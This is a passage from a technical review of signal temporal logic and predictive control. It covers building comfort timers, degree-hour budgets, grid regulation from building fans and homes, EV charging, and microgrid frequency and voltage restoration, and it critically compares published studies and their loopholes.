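Equipment supplies more cases. The settings for a rooftop unit in Johnson Controls' *Timeouts and Delays* include a minimum off time for the exhaust fan and a delay that lets the supply-air temperature settle. With u = 1 when the fan runs, one-minute steps and a minimum off time of ten minutes, the fan rule in STL is

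□ ((u = 1 and ◇[1, 1] u = 0) ⇒ □[1, 10 min] u = 0)

If the fan is on now and off a minute later, it must stay off for ten samples. The optimizer sets when the fan stops, and therefore when the ten samples begin. A controller that switches a fan on and off already has a binary variable for it at every step, so the rule adds only linear constraints between those variables. These constraints have the same form as the minimum run times that power engineers write for generators.

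Standard control sequences contain many such timers. Guideline 36, published by the American engineering society ASHRAE, sets out sequences for heating and ventilating larger buildings. An addendum by ASHRAE (2026) covers fan arrays that start in stages. A system with many stages could take hours to reach the required number, so the addendum shortens the default delay between stages to five minutes, which was stable in tests in several buildings. It also changes the rule for starting another stage, which now starts if either the existing air-flow criterion is met or the duct pressure is below its set-point.

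An optimizer can enforce the delay with one linear constraint per minute. If c_k is 1 when a stage starts at minute k, then c_k + … + c_(k+4) ≤ 1 allows at most one start in any five consecutive minutes. The library controller, however, plans in half-hour steps, which are too long to represent a five-minute delay. Planning the same 12 hours minute by minute would take 720 steps instead of 24, with binary variables at each one. It is usually easier to let the predictive controller choose temperatures and leave the timers to the equipment's own controls, as Pergantis and colleagues did by having their controller send set-points to a thermostat.

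Guideline 36 sequences are also procedures, whereas an STL formula describes an acceptable result. One of these sequences, "trim and respond", repeatedly moves a set-point a little in the direction that saves energy, then moves it back when enough zones request more heating, cooling or air. ASHRAE (2019) proposed changing the procedure so that it no longer trims at every time step. A programmer can implement either version without an optimizer. STL may be more useful after the program is installed, in its original role of checking recorded signals. An engineer could run the formula for a five-minute delay over the building's logs to see whether the program respects that delay.

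According to ASHRAE's *Addendum s to Guideline 36-2021* (2024), most of these resets came with a default value of 2, which people seldom changed on actual projects even though it may waste energy in many larger systems. A formula would show that number more clearly than a block of control code, but someone would still have to decide whether to change it.

### Hours and degree-hours

Comfort standards often use measures that cover a whole season. ASHRAE 55 in North America and EN 16798-1 in Europe, with their accompanying guidance, use measures such as the number of occupied hours outside the comfort range, or those hours weighted by how far the temperature was outside it. The weighted measure is the Kelvin-hour (or degree-hour) from the first section.

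Degree-hours fit easily into a linear program. For each step, introduce a slack variable s_k for the size of the violation, and let B be the budget:

s_k ≥ T_min − T_k, s_k ≥ T_k − T_max, s_k ≥ 0

Δt·(s_0 + … + s_(N−1)) ≤ B

The optimizer can set s_k above the true violation but not below it, so any plan that satisfies the last constraint keeps the predicted degree-hours within the budget. The five-sample trace in the first section has 0.25 degree-hours, so it passes with a budget of 0.3 and fails with 0.2.

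Limiting the number of hot hours is harder than limiting degree-hours, because an hour counts in full however small the violation. With a limit of 24 °C, one hour at 26 °C and one at 24 °C give two degree-hours and one hot hour, while two hours at 25 °C give two degree-hours and two hot hours. A limit on hot hours is therefore nonconvex, for the same reason as the "eventually" requirement in the previous section. It needs a binary variable for each hour to mark whether that hour is hot, and one constraint on the sum of these variables.

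Basic STL cannot state either rule directly, because it has no operator that adds up margins or counts how often a condition holds. For a fixed number of samples, a formula can encode a count by listing combinations. "At most five of these 24 hours are too warm" means that every group of six hours contains at least one that is cool enough. The formula needs one "or" clause for each of the 134,596 such groups.

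The usual way to limit degree-hours is to add a variable E to the building model that grows by Δt·s_k at each step. The formula □ (E ≤ B) then enforces the budget. This works well, but the sum is computed in the model, and the formula only sets its upper limit. Extended versions of STL have operators for accumulated quantities, but using them means leaving the standard language and its tools.

A degree-hour budget treats an hour at 1 °C too cold the same as 15 minutes at 4 °C too cold. Adding a hard temperature limit restricts how far the temperature can stray. Limiting how long each violation lasts requires a timed rule, so budgets and timed rules complement each other.

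Shi and Jones limit comfort violations with a budget, without using temporal logic. The user sets the average violation allowed per 15-minute step, in Kelvin-hours. At each step, the controller adds this allowance to a running balance and subtracts the violation that occurred. With their settings, a balance of 0.3 Kelvin-hours widens the comfort band by 0.3 °C, less a safety margin for prediction errors, and a cap limits the widening. When the balance is negative, only the safety margin applies, so the controller plans within a band narrower than the original.

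The first test of the budget controller used a simulated house in Brussels over the two weeks around the winter's heaviest heating load. With an allowance of 0.005 Kelvin-hours of violation per step, the controller used 31.9% less energy than the simulator's built-in controller and caused 36.2% less violation. Most of the energy saving was not due to the budget, since conventional MPC with soft limits saved a similar amount and used slightly less energy than the budget controller at equal violation. The budget made the amount of violation more predictable. An allowance of 0.02 led to an average of 0.0198, whereas users of the conventional controller have to find a suitable penalty by trial and error.

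In the Swiss house, the controller ran for three six-day periods while people lived there. With allowances of 0.015 and 0.030, the averages were 0.0145 and 0.0278. With an allowance of 0.050, the average was only 0.0284 because mild weather kept the house warm without much heating. The runs took place in different weather between February and May, so their energy use can't be compared fairly. They show that a controller using only continuous variables can run a real heat pump under a comfort requirement like those found in standards.

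### Timed formulas in simulated rooms

STL papers that include a timed condition on indoor temperature tend to use the room as a worked example. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) simulates a single zone in one-minute steps. The comfort range is 20–25 °C, and the room must correct any deviation within five minutes:

□[0, 10 min] ◇[0, 5 min] (20 ≤ T ≤ 25)

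This formula has the loophole described in the previous section. One sample inside the range in every six is enough to satisfy it, although the requirement in the accompanying text is a comfortable temperature at all times.

The study only monitors the room and does not control it. For each minute, the software computes the set of temperatures from which some heater setting could still satisfy the formula. In the example, one trace is inside that set at minute 13 and another is outside it. No heater setting can stop the second trace from violating the formula, so the monitor can raise the alarm before the deadline. An ordinary thermostat alarm reacts only once the temperature has been wrong for too long. Such a monitor could run beside any controller, including a conventional one, which makes it a more promising use of the logic than restating a heating schedule.

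*Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction* (2023) does control the temperature. A public hall adjoins two meeting rooms whose occupants set their own heating. Within the first four minutes, the hall must come within 5 °C of both rooms and then remain so for an hour. A neural network forecasts the temperatures of the meeting rooms, and the controller allows for forecast errors estimated from 500 simulated trajectories. The researchers aimed to meet the formula with a probability of at least 85%. They ran each version of the controller 1,000 times in simulation:

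| Encoding | Planning | Runs with an initial plan | Runs that met the formula | Average margin (°C) | Average computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | once, at the start | 1,000 | 955 | 0.15 | 0.148 |
| Boolean | again at every step | 999 | 986 | 0.07 | 5.90 |
| Margin | once, at the start | 927 | 927 | 2.92 | 1.79 |
| Margin | again at every step | 923 | 890 | 2.80 | 147.29 |

All four versions exceeded the target. The Boolean versions minimized heating effort and stayed close to the 5 °C limit, while the margin versions maximized the distance from it. Replanning helped the Boolean version but hurt the margin version, which the researchers attribute to the nonconvex problem and their solver's performance. With replanning, the margin version also took about 25 times as long as the Boolean one.

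The comparison covers only variants of the same method, so it cannot show whether the logic was needed. The formula allows only three start times, at zero, two and four minutes. For the versions that plan once, an engineer could instead solve a problem with ordinary temperature limits for each start time and keep the best plan. The model also makes heating the hall easy. If the printed coefficients are rates per minute, full heating takes the hall from 5 °C to almost 19 °C in four minutes, far faster than the Indiana house in the first section could warm up.

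*Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) simulates a ring of 1,000 heated rooms. Each room has its own feedback rule, which avoids one huge optimization, and all the rooms met their formulas in the required time. *Koopman-Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Temperature Regulation* (2022), also a simulation, applies STL to a heat pump that supplies warm water, controlling the temperature of one layer of the storage tank. Its controller replaces the nonlinear model of the plant with a linear one that has more variables, to keep the optimization manageable.

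## Demand response and regulation services from buildings

Because a building stores heat, its operator has some choice about when to use electricity. The Indiana house from the first section takes about 6.5 kWh of heat to change by one degree. If its heat pump moves three units of heat for each unit of electricity, cooling the house by one extra degree at midday uses about 2 kWh of surplus solar energy, and the heat pump can run less afterwards. The benefit fades as heat leaks back in. With the fitted value of a = 0.8 per hour, 80% of the extra degree is left after one hour and about a third after five, so the method is better at shifting demand by an hour or two than from noon to midnight.

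Shifting buildings' electricity use to times of high solar output helps the local network. When rooftop panels produce more than the neighborhood uses, the surplus flows backwards along the distribution line and raises its voltage, and the transformers wear out sooner because they adjust more often. Buildings can also provide regulation, which corrects small mismatches between supply and demand within seconds. They do this by using slightly less power during a shortage and slightly more during a surplus.

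How quickly equipment can change its power use determines which services it can provide. *Frequency Analysis of Solar PV Power to Enable Optimal Building Load Control* (Olama, Dong and colleagues, 2020) uses measurements of a 13 kW solar panel's output, taken every second for a year at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. About 98% of the energy was in variations slower than roughly 15 minutes, which on/off air conditioners, water heaters and refrigerators can follow. Almost all the rest was in variations between 10 seconds and 15 minutes, which suit fans and variable-speed equipment. The 98% comes mainly from the sun's daily rise and fall, so it doesn't mean that passing clouds are a minor problem. A load can also absorb power only when someone has a use for the heat or cold, and the water heater in the study ran for only 283 hours in the year.

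### Fans as a fast reserve

*Model Predictive Control of Regulation Services from Commercial Buildings* (Maasoumy, Sanandaji and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of fast regulation in a working building, Sutardja-Dai Hall at Berkeley. The researchers changed the set-point for air pressure in the ventilation ducts, which made the supply fans speed up or slow down. Fan power changed by up to 25% within a few seconds, with no noticeable effect on temperatures in 15 randomly chosen rooms.

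A fan's power is proportional to the cube of its speed, so a fan running 6.4% slower uses 18% less power. The researchers estimated that 18% of fan power was available on average, or 24 kW for the whole building. They scaled this up by floor area and estimated that American commercial buildings could provide at least 4 GW, though a single building is weak evidence for a national estimate.

These experiments measured how far and how fast the fans could move. They didn't involve temporal logic, and the fans didn't respond to a live grid signal. The controllers that decide how to use such a reserve ran only in simulation.

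### Two controllers for the same grid

Both Maasoumy and colleagues and Raman and colleagues simulated two grid areas connected by a transmission line. In each area, the frequency changes according to

M·dω/dt = −D·ω + P_gen − P_load − P_tie + P_bld

Here ω is the deviation of the frequency from its normal value, M describes the inertia of the rotating machines, and D is a damping coefficient. The power terms are changes in generation, demand, exports to the other area and the buildings' contribution. A building that uses 1 kW less has the same effect as a generator that produces 1 kW more, so P_bld counts as supply. Further equations describe the delays in the turbines and their speed controls.

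In this notation, the ACE is P_tie + β·ω, where the constant β converts a frequency deviation into power. Grids already have automatic generation control, which adds up this error over time and adjusts the generators to remove it. Both simulations keep that system and add a predictive controller for the buildings. Two limits apply to the buildings' contribution at every step k:

P_min ≤ P_bld(k) ≤ P_max and |P_bld(k+1) − P_bld(k)| ≤ λ

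The second is a ramp limit, which prevents the contribution from changing too quickly. Both are ordinary linear constraints.

The earlier controller minimizes the ACE and uses the buildings as freely as these limits allow, whereas the STL controller minimizes the use of the buildings and requires the ACE in both areas to satisfy the timed rule from the first section.

| | Maasoumy and colleagues | Raman and colleagues |
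|---|---|---|
| Quantity minimized | Sum of squared ACE | Sum of squared building contributions |
| Requirement on the ACE | None | Below 0.01 again within τ = 5 or 10 s |
| Type of problem | Quadratic program | Quadratic program with binary variables |
| Reported results | Typical size of the ACE and frequency deviations, solver times | Plot of the ACE in one area for both deadlines |

Maasoumy and colleagues simulated 100 seconds in one-second steps. With a horizon of ten steps, the solver took 0.02 seconds on average and never more than 0.03. Frequency deviations shrank when the buildings could contribute more power or change it faster. Demand forecasts also helped, but looking more than about ten seconds ahead brought little further improvement.

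In the simulations, the buildings' maximum contribution ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 "per unit", meaning as a fraction of a reference power. If the reference is the area's rated generating power, as is usual, even 0.1 is a large contribution. By comparison, the 24 kW from the fans of Sutardja-Dai Hall is only about 2.5% of that building's peak demand. The results show what a large, fast reserve could do for a grid, but supplying that reserve would take much more than building fans.

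Raman, Maasoumy and Donzé first described the STL version in *Model Predictive Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2014), where they called their simulation results preliminary. The 2017 article shows the ACE in one area returning below 0.01 in time for both values of τ. It does not report the average ACE, the amount of building power used or the solver times. Solver times matter more here than in the library simulation because the controller must finish computing within five seconds.

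Neither article compares the two controllers on the same disturbance with the same measures of success, although Maasoumy worked on both. Each controller would probably do better on its own measure, since one uses the buildings to make the ACE small and the other tolerates some ACE to use the buildings less. A useful test would record ACE and building power for both controllers and for a conventional controller that minimizes a weighted sum of the two. Changing the weight would show how much each extra unit of building power reduces the ACE. The STL controller would justify its binary variables if it achieved a combination of ACE and building power that no choice of weight could match, or if operators care about meeting a deadline rather than about the average error.

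### One good second in six

The ACE formula has the same loophole as the 30-minute comfort rule, since the error must return below its threshold but does not have to stay there. With one-second samples, one sample below the threshold in every six is enough to satisfy the formula when τ = 5, and one in every eleven is enough when τ = 10.

A simplified example shows why an optimizer would take advantage of this. Suppose a lasting shortage produces an ACE of 0.05, and each unit of building contribution reduces it by one unit immediately. The ramp limit is 0.02 per second, and an ACE of exactly 0.01 is acceptable. The cheapest plan repeats this pattern:

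| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| ACE | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The sum of squared contributions is 0.0024 per cycle. Holding the ACE at 0.01 would require a contribution of 0.04 every second, for a sum of 0.0096 per cycle. The pulsed plan satisfies the formula with a quarter of that sum, but it leaves an average ACE of about 0.037. It also makes the fans speed up and slow down every six seconds for almost no benefit to the grid.

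The simulated grid limits this trick because its frequency takes time to respond to a change in power and its generators gradually remove a lasting shortage. But the formula still allows the trick, and the objective rewards it.

Requiring the ACE to stay low for, say, 30 seconds after it returns would close the loophole, as it does for the room, but this requirement is harder to satisfy on a grid. Demand fluctuates constantly, and a new disturbance 20 seconds after the last one could violate the requirement before any controller could react. A simpler remedy is to keep the deadline and add the squared ACE to the cost function, which penalizes every second above the threshold. This restores the earlier controller's objective, and the logic then only has to enforce a maximum recovery time.

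### Homes that follow the sun

The timed rule fits solar tracking more naturally, because a short departure from the comfort band may be reasonable if it lets the building use more local power. Wu, Olama and colleagues (2020) simulated this trade-off in *Signal temporal logic control for residential HVAC systems*, as part of a research project at Oak Ridge.

Wu and colleagues study houses whose heating and cooling systems can only be on or off. The controller is designed to match the houses' total consumption to the available solar power, and it may let a house leave its comfort band for a short, preset time. They report that solar tracking improved in simulation, but give no figure in their abstract. They say their method can include timed constraints, unlike "most, if not all" others, including traditional MPC. This overstates the difference, because an engineer can add the same constraints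 to conventional MPC with a few binary variables.

It is also important to separate the effect of the timed rule from the effect of allowing wider temperatures. Suppose an air conditioner cools a house by 0.5 °C in ten minutes, and the house warms by 0.25 °C in ten minutes when it is off. The house starts at 23 °C, and there is enough sunshine to run the air conditioner for the next hour. Three temperature rules give these plans:

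| Rule | Ten-minute periods on | Temperature after each period (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Never below 22 °C | 3 | 22.5, 22.0, 22.25, 22.5, 22.0, 22.25 |
| Below 22 °C for up to 20 minutes, never below 21 °C | 4 | 22.5, 22.0, 22.25, 22.5, 22.0, 21.5 |
| Never below 21 °C | 4 | 22.5, 22.0, 21.5, 21.0, 21.25, 21.5 |

The timed rule and the wide band without a timer both allow one more period of solar use than the narrow band, but the house returns to a comfortable temperature sooner under the timed rule. If the air conditioner stays off after the sunny hour, the house takes 20 minutes from its first reading below 22 °C to return to that limit under the timed rule, and 50 minutes under the wide band.

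This ordering holds in general for a single plan, because every plan that stays in the narrow band satisfies the timed rule, and every plan that satisfies the timed rule stays in the wide band. The best tracking under the wide band is therefore at least as good as under the timed rule. Temporal logic cannot improve tracking by itself, but it can make a wider band more acceptable to the people in the house.

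Other simulations from the same research project fit this explanation. The project's final report, *Dynamic Building Load Control to Facilitate High Penetration of Solar Photovoltaic Generation* (Kuruganti, Olama and colleagues, 2021), describes conventional MPC for 45 buildings with a temperature band of 24–28 °C. The controller usually matched the solar signal to within 1 kW, but failed to follow it near the end of the run. The researchers then let the controller drop the temperature limits whenever no plan could satisfy them, and tracking improved without any temporal logic.

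Adding more houses can make temperature excursions unnecessary. Dong, Olama and colleagues (2018), in *Model Predictive Control of Building On/Off HVAC Systems*, found that conventional MPC tracked solar power well in simulation without sacrificing comfort when enough units took part. With few units, it is harder to achieve both. In *Model-free Load Control for High Penetration of Solar Photovoltaic Generation* (2017), a controller that uses no thermal model ran 13 simulated buildings, and a tight tracking tolerance pushed one or two slightly below their comfort limits.

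### Total time and switching

Limiting the length of each excursion doesn't limit the total time outside the band. A house that is allowed to be too cold for 20 minutes at a time can return to the band briefly and leave it again, and could spend most of a sunny afternoon outside it. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the language so that a formula can restrict the total time a condition holds within an interval. In conventional MPC, the limit on hot hours from the previous section does this.

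Frequent switching is another drawback of solar tracking. In simulations of 100 buildings, Kuruganti and colleagues found that their controller nearly doubled how often equipment switched on or off, compared with ordinary thermostats. They considered this acceptable, and showed that sharing the work among more units reduces the switching. *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (2015) shows how to state a limit on switching formally. In one of its examples, a zone outside the comfort range must return within a given time, and its equipment may switch at most n times on the way. The intended use is to check scheduling algorithms. An optimizer that already has an on/off variable for each step can count the switches with linear constraints.

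### Field tests in a church gymnasium

The Oak Ridge project's final report describes two control methods, conventional MPC and the model-free method, but the project used only MPC at a working site. The STL paper appears in the report's list of publications.

The site was a church recreation center in Knoxville, Tennessee, where six rooftop units cool a basketball court and two racquetball courts. Every ten minutes, the controller planned one hour ahead and chose which units to run. It switched them by moving the set-points of ordinary smart thermostats 3 °F above or below the current temperature. In most tests, the rooms had to stay between 68 and 74 °F (20.0–23.3 °C). The solar signal was replayed from historical records rather than measured live.

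Temperatures stayed within their limits in two early tests of two and four hours, but tracking was somewhat worse in the longer one. Six more tests between August and November lasted three to four hours each and gave fairly consistent results. Communication problems prevented the researchers from using the power meters, so they calculated consumption from the number of units that were on. They report that it followed the general shape of the signal satisfactorily, but give no numerical error.

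Some error was unavoidable with so few units. Four have a cooling capacity of 10 tons and two have 7.5 tons, so together they can produce only 15 levels of output and cannot exactly match a solar signal that falls between two levels.

The building model caused more trouble than the solar forecast. In simulation, raising the random noise in the forecast from 10% to 50% increased the tracking error by only about 17%. In the real building, the effect of switching a unit sometimes appeared one or two control periods late, which a simple thermal model could not capture. During another test the following spring, a supervisor had to step in to keep the temperature within bounds. The controller also lagged when the solar signal suddenly fell.

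A timed formula might have allowed some brief excursions, but it would not have solved these problems, because an STL controller relies on the same kind of model to predict whether a room will return to its permitted range in time.

### Vehicle charging

Electric cars are another large flexible load, and their requirements sound like temporal logic. A driver who plugs in at 11 p.m. might want the battery to reach 80% within eight hours:

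◇[0, 8 h] (charge ≥ 80%)

The "eventually" operator normally requires binary variables, but it doesn't here if the car can only charge. The charge then never falls while the car is plugged in, so if it reaches 80% at any time in the night, it is still at least 80% at 7 a.m. The formula is therefore equivalent to one linear constraint on the final charge.

If the car can also return power to the grid, the controller could charge the battery to 80% by 2 a.m., sell the energy at a good price and leave the battery empty by morning while still satisfying the formula. The driver therefore needs a requirement on the charge at departure, which is again one linear constraint. Binary variables become useful for rules such as a minimum charging time once charging has started.

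Published STL controllers for vehicle charging seem to be scarce, perhaps because the basic requirement is easy to write without the logic. Recent work on temporal logic in energy systems includes *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026), but it deals with controlling the power electronics that convert alternating to direct current and does not address when a flexible load should run.

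## Frequency and voltage control in microgrids

Timed logic suits frequency and voltage protection particularly well because the protection equipment already uses timers. Frequency, normally 60 Hz in North America, falls when demand exceeds generation. A protective relay disconnects a generator or a group of customers only if the frequency stays out of range for a set time. Taousser, Olama and colleagues note in *Model predictive control for voltage restoration in microgrids using temporal logic specifications* (2020) that grid codes for small generators, such as the IEEE 1547 standard, also limit both the size and the duration of a deviation.

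Microgrids need frequency limits more than large grids do. They have few rotating machines to slow a change in frequency, so losing one generator can push the frequency out of range within a second.

### A relay rule as a formula

Zhang, Olama and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Distributed Energy Resources in Microgrids with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give a typical rule: a generator's speed must not deviate by more than 1.5 Hz for 0.1 seconds. If Δf is the deviation, the relay trips when this formula holds:

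□[0, 0.1 s] (|Δf| > 1.5)

The controller has to prevent that at all times. "Not always outside the range" means "inside it at least once", so the requirement is

□ ◇[0, 0.1 s] (|Δf| ≤ 1.5)

This has the same form as the 30-minute comfort rule. There it was a loophole that one cool sample was enough. Here it is correct, because a simple relay restarts its timer as soon as the frequency returns to its range. (A relay that resets slowly needs a stricter formula.)

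With steps of 0.02 seconds, each window contains six samples, and at least one of the six binary variables must equal 1.

The published controllers require the frequency or voltage to recover by a deadline and then stay in range. This rule is safer than one that only resets a relay, and it often needs no binary variables.

### Storage after a short circuit

An early example is *Optimal Energy Storage Control for Frequency Regulation under Temporal Logic Specifications*, a 2017 conference paper by Xu, Julius and Chow. They extended it in a journal article, *Energy Storage Controller Synthesis for Power Systems With Temporal Logic Specifications*. Both papers use metric temporal logic (MTL), a close relative of STL, and report only simulation results.

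The simulated system has two generators, rated at 82 and 160 MVA, with energy storage near each. It is connected to an "infinite bus", meaning a grid so large that its frequency never changes, so it is part of a large grid rather than a microgrid. A short circuit on one line lasts 0.19 to 0.20 seconds. The generators cannot deliver all their power during the fault, so they speed up.

Let ω be a generator's speed deviation in radians per second and δ its angle relative to the large grid. Counting time from the end of the fault, each generator must satisfy

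□ (ω ≤ 10) and □[2 s, 10 s] (|ω| ≤ 2 and |δ| ≤ π/2)

The two speed limits correspond to about 1.6 and 0.3 Hz. The formula contains only "always" and "and", so it reduces to ordinary limits, some of which take effect two seconds after the fault.

The robustness margin also guides the search for a plan. The power equations are nonlinear, so the researchers did not use a MILP. Their software simulates a plan, finds the moment and the condition with the smallest margin, and changes the storage power to increase that margin. Once the whole formula holds with a margin of 0.3, the software works on reducing the use of storage, and returns to improving the margin whenever it falls too low. It stops after at most 100 rounds. The search can get stuck in a poor local solution, so the software repeats it from several starting plans.

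The researchers also use the margin to guarantee that trajectories close to the simulated one satisfy the formula. They surround the simulated trajectory with a tube and prove that any trajectory that starts inside it stays inside. If the tube is narrower than the margin, every trajectory in it satisfies the formula. In the journal article, a single simulation of a 0.195-second fault covers all durations from 0.19 to 0.20 seconds. The proof assumes that the model is exact and that the storage delivers precisely the power requested.

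The only baseline was the same system with no storage input, in which the generators lost synchronism soon after the fault. With the controller, the storage absorbed power for the first one or two seconds, then returned some to keep the frequency from falling too low, and did little after five seconds. The simulations show that fast storage can keep the generators in this system synchronized, but not whether a conventional storage controller could do the same.

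Xu and colleagues also compared two ways of applying their plans. One follows a precomputed plan without corrections. The other uses a feedback controller, which divides the system's possible states into 94 regions and applies a linear rule in each. They simulated 20 faults with an unexpected extra disturbance in the first 0.2 seconds. One generator's speed deviation crossed the limit of −2 radians per second with the precomputed plan but stayed within it with feedback.

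### Allowing for random wind

A later study adds wind power and its random variations. Xu, Julius and colleagues (2019), in *Controller Synthesis of Wind Turbine Generator and Energy Storage System*, simulate a 600 MW thermal plant, a wind farm with 200 turbines of 1.5 MW each, and energy storage. The thermal plant suddenly loses one of its four units, or 150 MW. The frequency requirement is

□[0, 5 s] (|Δf| ≤ 0.5) and □[2 s, 5 s] (|Δf| ≤ 0.4)

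Another limit keeps the turbines' rotor speed within 10 Hz of normal. With a linear model, these requirements give a linear program without binary variables.

The researchers want the formula to hold with a probability of at least 95%. They plan for a system without random wind, and use a theorem to bound how far the real trajectory can drift from the plan. If α measures the strength of the random disturbance, T is the duration and γ is a bound on the squared distance, suitably weighted, then

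P(the squared distance stays below γ for the whole time) > 1 − α·T/γ

For a 95% probability over five seconds, γ must be 100α. The planned trajectory must then stay far enough inside the limits to allow for this drift.

The allowance tightens each frequency limit by about 0.22 Hz, so the plan must stay within 0.28 Hz at first and 0.19 Hz after two seconds. Two-thirds of the allowance covers uncertainty about the starting state, since the system keeps changing while the software computes the plan, and the other third covers the wind. Faster computation could therefore relax the limits more than a better description of the wind would.

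This study also tested an unanticipated extra power loss of 380 MW during the first 0.1 seconds. In 100 random simulations with each controller, the formula held in 81 with the precomputed plan and in all 100 with feedback. The 19 failures don't contradict the 95% guarantee, which covers random wind but not an additional fault. They do show how much a controller can depend on anticipating the disturbance.

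### On/off support from wind turbines

Zhang and colleagues simulate an actual microgrid with one 2 MW diesel generator and two 1 MW wind turbines. Most wind turbines do not respond to grid frequency, but they can briefly supply extra power by taking energy from their spinning rotors. The controller decides when each turbine should do so, using a support signal that is either on or off and has a fixed strength.

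According to the coefficients in the article, switching on the signal immediately raises a turbine's output by about 0.13 MW. The rotor then slows down, and the extra power falls by nearly two-thirds within 3.6 seconds. If the signal goes off after two seconds, the turbine delivers about 0.06 MW less than before the disturbance until its rotor regains speed. Switching off too early can therefore cause a second dip in frequency.

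The disturbance is a sudden power shortage of 0.7 MW. The frequency must always stay within 0.5 Hz of normal, and it must also satisfy

□ (|Δf| ≥ 0.45 ⇒ ◇[0, 1 s] □ (|Δf| ≤ 0.45))

If the frequency deviation reaches 0.45 Hz, it must fall below that level within one second and stay below it for the rest of the plan. The second "always" in the formula adds the requirement to stay below, which the comfort rule lacks. The optimizer minimizes the time the turbines spend in support mode, plus a penalty for each time they switch on.

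The plan covers four seconds in steps of 0.02 seconds, so the two turbines alone need 400 binary variables. Such a problem takes too long to solve after the disturbance, because the frequency initially falls at about 1 Hz per second and would reach the 0.45 Hz threshold in roughly half a second. The controller therefore computes a schedule in advance for the worst expected disturbance and updates it as conditions change. When the measured frequency crosses a threshold, the turbines carry out the stored schedule.

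This is a practical solution, but the schedule has the same weakness as the precomputed plans of Xu and colleagues. It suits one disturbance, and the turbines follow it without correction.

The baseline was the same optimization with only the 0.5 Hz limit. Adding the timed rule made the turbines spend more time in support mode, as expected with an extra constraint. The comparison does not show how much less time they spend in that mode than they would under a stricter fixed limit.

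### An error of 0.015 Hz

Zhang and colleagues then tested the schedule on a more detailed model. The optimizer uses one differential equation for each wind turbine, whereas the detailed model uses ten and is nonlinear. The schedule satisfied the timed rule in the simple model but violated it in the detailed one, even though predicted power output was similar in both.

The researchers fixed this by lowering the threshold in the optimization from 0.45 to 0.435 Hz. The turbines then gave more support, and the full model satisfied the original rule. The correction is easy to apply, and conventional limits can be tightened in the same way. But the researchers chose the 0.015 Hz reduction for one disturbance and one operating condition, and they leave a systematic method for choosing it to future work.

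A plan that minimizes turbine support will often restore the frequency just before the deadline, so a small error in the model is enough to make the real system miss it. Satisfying the formula in the simplified model is therefore weak evidence that the real system will satisfy it, unless the margin is larger than the likely error.

### Fixed limits and steeper droop

Generators already respond to frequency through a governor, a device that increases the engine's power in proportion to the drop in frequency. This response is called droop. With a droop of 5%, a frequency drop of 5% (3 Hz) would raise the output from zero to full power, and a smaller percentage means a stronger response.

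The table shows what droop alone would achieve in standard linear models of the systems in the two wind studies. The models use the articles' values for inertia, delays and disturbance, and leave out random wind. The 5% droop comes from the article for the thermal plant and is an assumption for the diesel generator.

| System and response | Largest drop (Hz) | Drop after settling (Hz) | Meets the frequency rules? |
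|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal plant, 5% droop | 0.57 | 0.43 | No |
| Thermal plant, 3% droop | 0.44 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Diesel generator, 5% droop | 0.66 | 0.42 | No |
| Diesel generator, 2.5% droop | 0.46 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Diesel generator, 5% droop, with both turbines in support mode from the start | 0.46 | 0.42 | Yes |

In both systems, a stronger governor response meets the frequency requirements without storage, wind support or an optimizer. However, at 2.5% droop the diesel generator's frequency oscillates for several seconds before it settles, and a real engine may not be able to change its power as quickly as it does in the linear model. Retuning the governor is still the obvious alternative to a temporal-logic controller, and a convincing test of such a controller should include it.

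In the last row, the frequency stays slightly more than 0.45 Hz below normal for about 0.4 seconds. This does no harm if the protection equipment tolerates it, but a fixed limit of 0.45 Hz would rule it out and require more support. A fixed limit of 0.5 Hz would allow it, but would also allow the frequency to stay 0.49 Hz below normal indefinitely. The timed rule can avoid both problems by combining a loose limit for the first moments with a tighter one afterwards.

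An engineer can get nearly the same effect with two fixed limits. The frequency must stay within 0.5 Hz at all times, and within 0.45 Hz from, say, 1.5 seconds after the disturbance. These limits need no binary variables except those for the turbines' on/off signals. The full formula adds only some flexibility, because its deadline depends on when the frequency first crosses the threshold.

### Voltage restoration

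Voltage control uses similar rules. Storage can raise the voltage by injecting reactive power, which flows back and forth between the source and the grid and delivers no net energy. Two simulation studies from the same research group use storage this way.

Taousser and colleagues model a generator that supplies a load through one line, with storage next to the load. The load suddenly increases by about 70%. If the voltage deviates by more than 1%, it must return to within 1% in two seconds and stay there:

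□ (|ΔV| > 0.01 ⇒ ◇[0, 2 s] □ (|ΔV| ≤ 0.01))

The controller estimates the size of the disturbance from the measured voltage and uses MPC with a four-second horizon, solving a MILP at each step. It also satisfied a version of the specification without the second "always".

*Voltage Restoration in Microgrids using Temporal Logic Specifications*, a companion paper by Taousser, Olama and colleagues, allows a 2% deviation and a five-second recovery time after a 70 kW load increase.

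Both studies report that the voltage recovered much faster with temporal logic than without it, but the controllers they compared differed in other ways as well. (The two studies measure the storage input on different scales.)

| Study | Controller | Limit on storage input | What the optimizer minimizes | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second rule | With logic | 0.4 | Storage use | Within 2 s |
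| Two-second rule | Without logic | 0.2 | Storage use plus voltage deviation | More than 5 s |
| Five-second rule | With logic | 7 or 10 | Storage use | Within 5 s |
| Five-second rule | Without logic | 4.5 or 6, and a limit on how fast the input can change | Storage use plus voltage deviation | More than 42 s or 60 s |

In each study, the controller without logic had less storage input available, and in the second it also had to change that input more slowly. Neither of these controllers was required to recover within two or five seconds. The objective function weighted a unit of storage input and a unit of voltage deviation equally, and a higher weight on voltage would probably have sped up the recovery.

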